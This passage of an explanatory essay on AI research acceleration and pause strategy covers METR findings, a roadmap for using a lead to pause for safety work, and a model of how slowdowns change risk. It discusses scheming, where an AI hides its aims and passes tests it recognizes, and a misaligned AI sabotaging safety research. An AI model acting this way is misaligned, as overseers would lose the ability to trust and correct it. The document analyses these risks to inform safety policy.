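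The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That would be well before the 2029 deal in Plan A.

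AI may speed up alignment research less than it speeds up AI research as a whole. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, while the answers to many alignment questions are hard to check. In one of his estimates for the roadmap, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the speed of AI research labor by some number, it multiplies the speed of safety research by that number to the power of 0.6. A threefold speedup in AI research labor would then make safety research about 1.9 times as fast, and a fifteenfold speedup would make it about 5 times as fast.

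During a race, alignment would therefore fall further behind as AI improved. During a pause, AI's help would be very valuable, since three months at five times the speed would produce 15 months of safety work. But people would have to check that work, and a misaligned AI might sabotage it. The roadmap forecasts that human understanding will become the main limit once AI can do most of the research, because smarter systems would have to wait for people to check their results.

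### How faster research shrinks a lead

A six-month lead can shrink to three months even if the capability gap stays the same. Suppose American labs are 60 points ahead of Chinese labs on some measure of ability, and both gain 10 points a month. Chinese labs would need six months to reach the present American level. If both gained 20 points a month instead, the gap would still be 60 points, but Chinese labs would need only three months.

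If AI doubles the speed of research in both countries to 20 points a month, the gap stays at 60 points, but China's catch-up time immediately falls to three months. The measured lead falls more slowly. After one month, China has reached a level that American labs reached five months earlier, and after three months the lead is down to three months. A government that watched only the measured lead would see the full change three months late.

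Under Greenblatt's rule, safety research would become about 1.5 times as fast. A three-month pause would then produce as much safety work as 4.5 months did before, so the United States would have lost a quarter of the work its lead could have allowed.

If American research alone sped up, however, the gap would be 120 points after six months, and China would need 12 months to close it at its old pace. METR studied one American company, so its findings can't show which case is closer to the truth. The American advantage in chips makes an uneven speedup plausible, but Chinese labs can also use AI to do research.

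### What the AI 2040 roadmap would do with a decade

Most of the roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen concerns a company with a lead of only a few months. The company would keep developing AI until its systems were capable enough to do all the remaining safety research if they were aligned. It would then pause and use most of its lead to find out whether it could trust them. It would keep some of the lead for after it handed the research over to them, because the systems would need time to make their successors safe.

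The hardest problem is scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well so that people will trust it. A scheming model would try to pass any test it recognized. Researchers would therefore practice on substitutes, such as models trained to act like schemers, and hope the methods that worked on these would also work on a real schemer. They would have to repeat this many times, and according to the roadmap, they might not be able to do so fast enough.

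A decade would let developers pause earlier as well as at the final stage, and they would not have to hand over control while the risk was still substantial. One of Plan A's authors says that many people would have years of access to AI of roughly human ability. Outside researchers would have more chances to find faults a company had missed. The same author accepts that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to manage what follows, and wishes the group had thought about this more carefully.

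A decade would also allow time for alternatives to trusting AI, such as whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human mind on a computer so that it can think at AI speed. The roadmap's very uncertain estimate is that this would take three to five years, with powerful AI doing much of the work and a budget of up to trillions of dollars. It describes emulation as almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

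A reader of *AI 2040* thought the best use of a long halt would be to make people more intelligent, since they might then solve problems that nobody can solve now. One of the scenario's authors replied that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He thought that raising the intelligence of the whole world would probably take more than 60 years.

### When delay adds risk

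A slowdown by one country can make the world less safe if the other keeps racing. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk below a limit. The rule reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if one ignores the follower, but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing. A rule that makes researchers use older AI models raises it to 87 percent.

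Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, so for a while two countries have very dangerous systems, and one of them has much weaker safety practices. Spreading the delay out works better in the model. If the leader uses 5 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout, the worldwide risk falls to 41 percent.

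This conflicts with the roadmap, which advises pausing late because AI can help most with safety research then. Gan's model assumes that better AI doesn't help safety research. If Greenblatt is right that AI could make safety research several times faster, a late pause would look considerably better than it does in the model. The leader would still have to resume before the follower caught up.

The roadmap also describes a case in which the United States could slow down early and give up almost none of its lead. If American labs have poor security and China advances mainly by using leaked American work, China slows down when those labs do. American companies could then get the most total time for safety work by moving only as fast as China could on its own. Better security would remove this reason to go slowly, but it would also give the United States a longer lead to use later.

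An agreement that collapses can add risk. A supporter of gradual development, arguing online against a 30-year halt, said that such arrangements often broke down in war games. If both countries have kept adding chips, a race after the collapse could go much faster than one today. Researchers would keep what they had learned during the delay but would have less time to apply it to the next systems.
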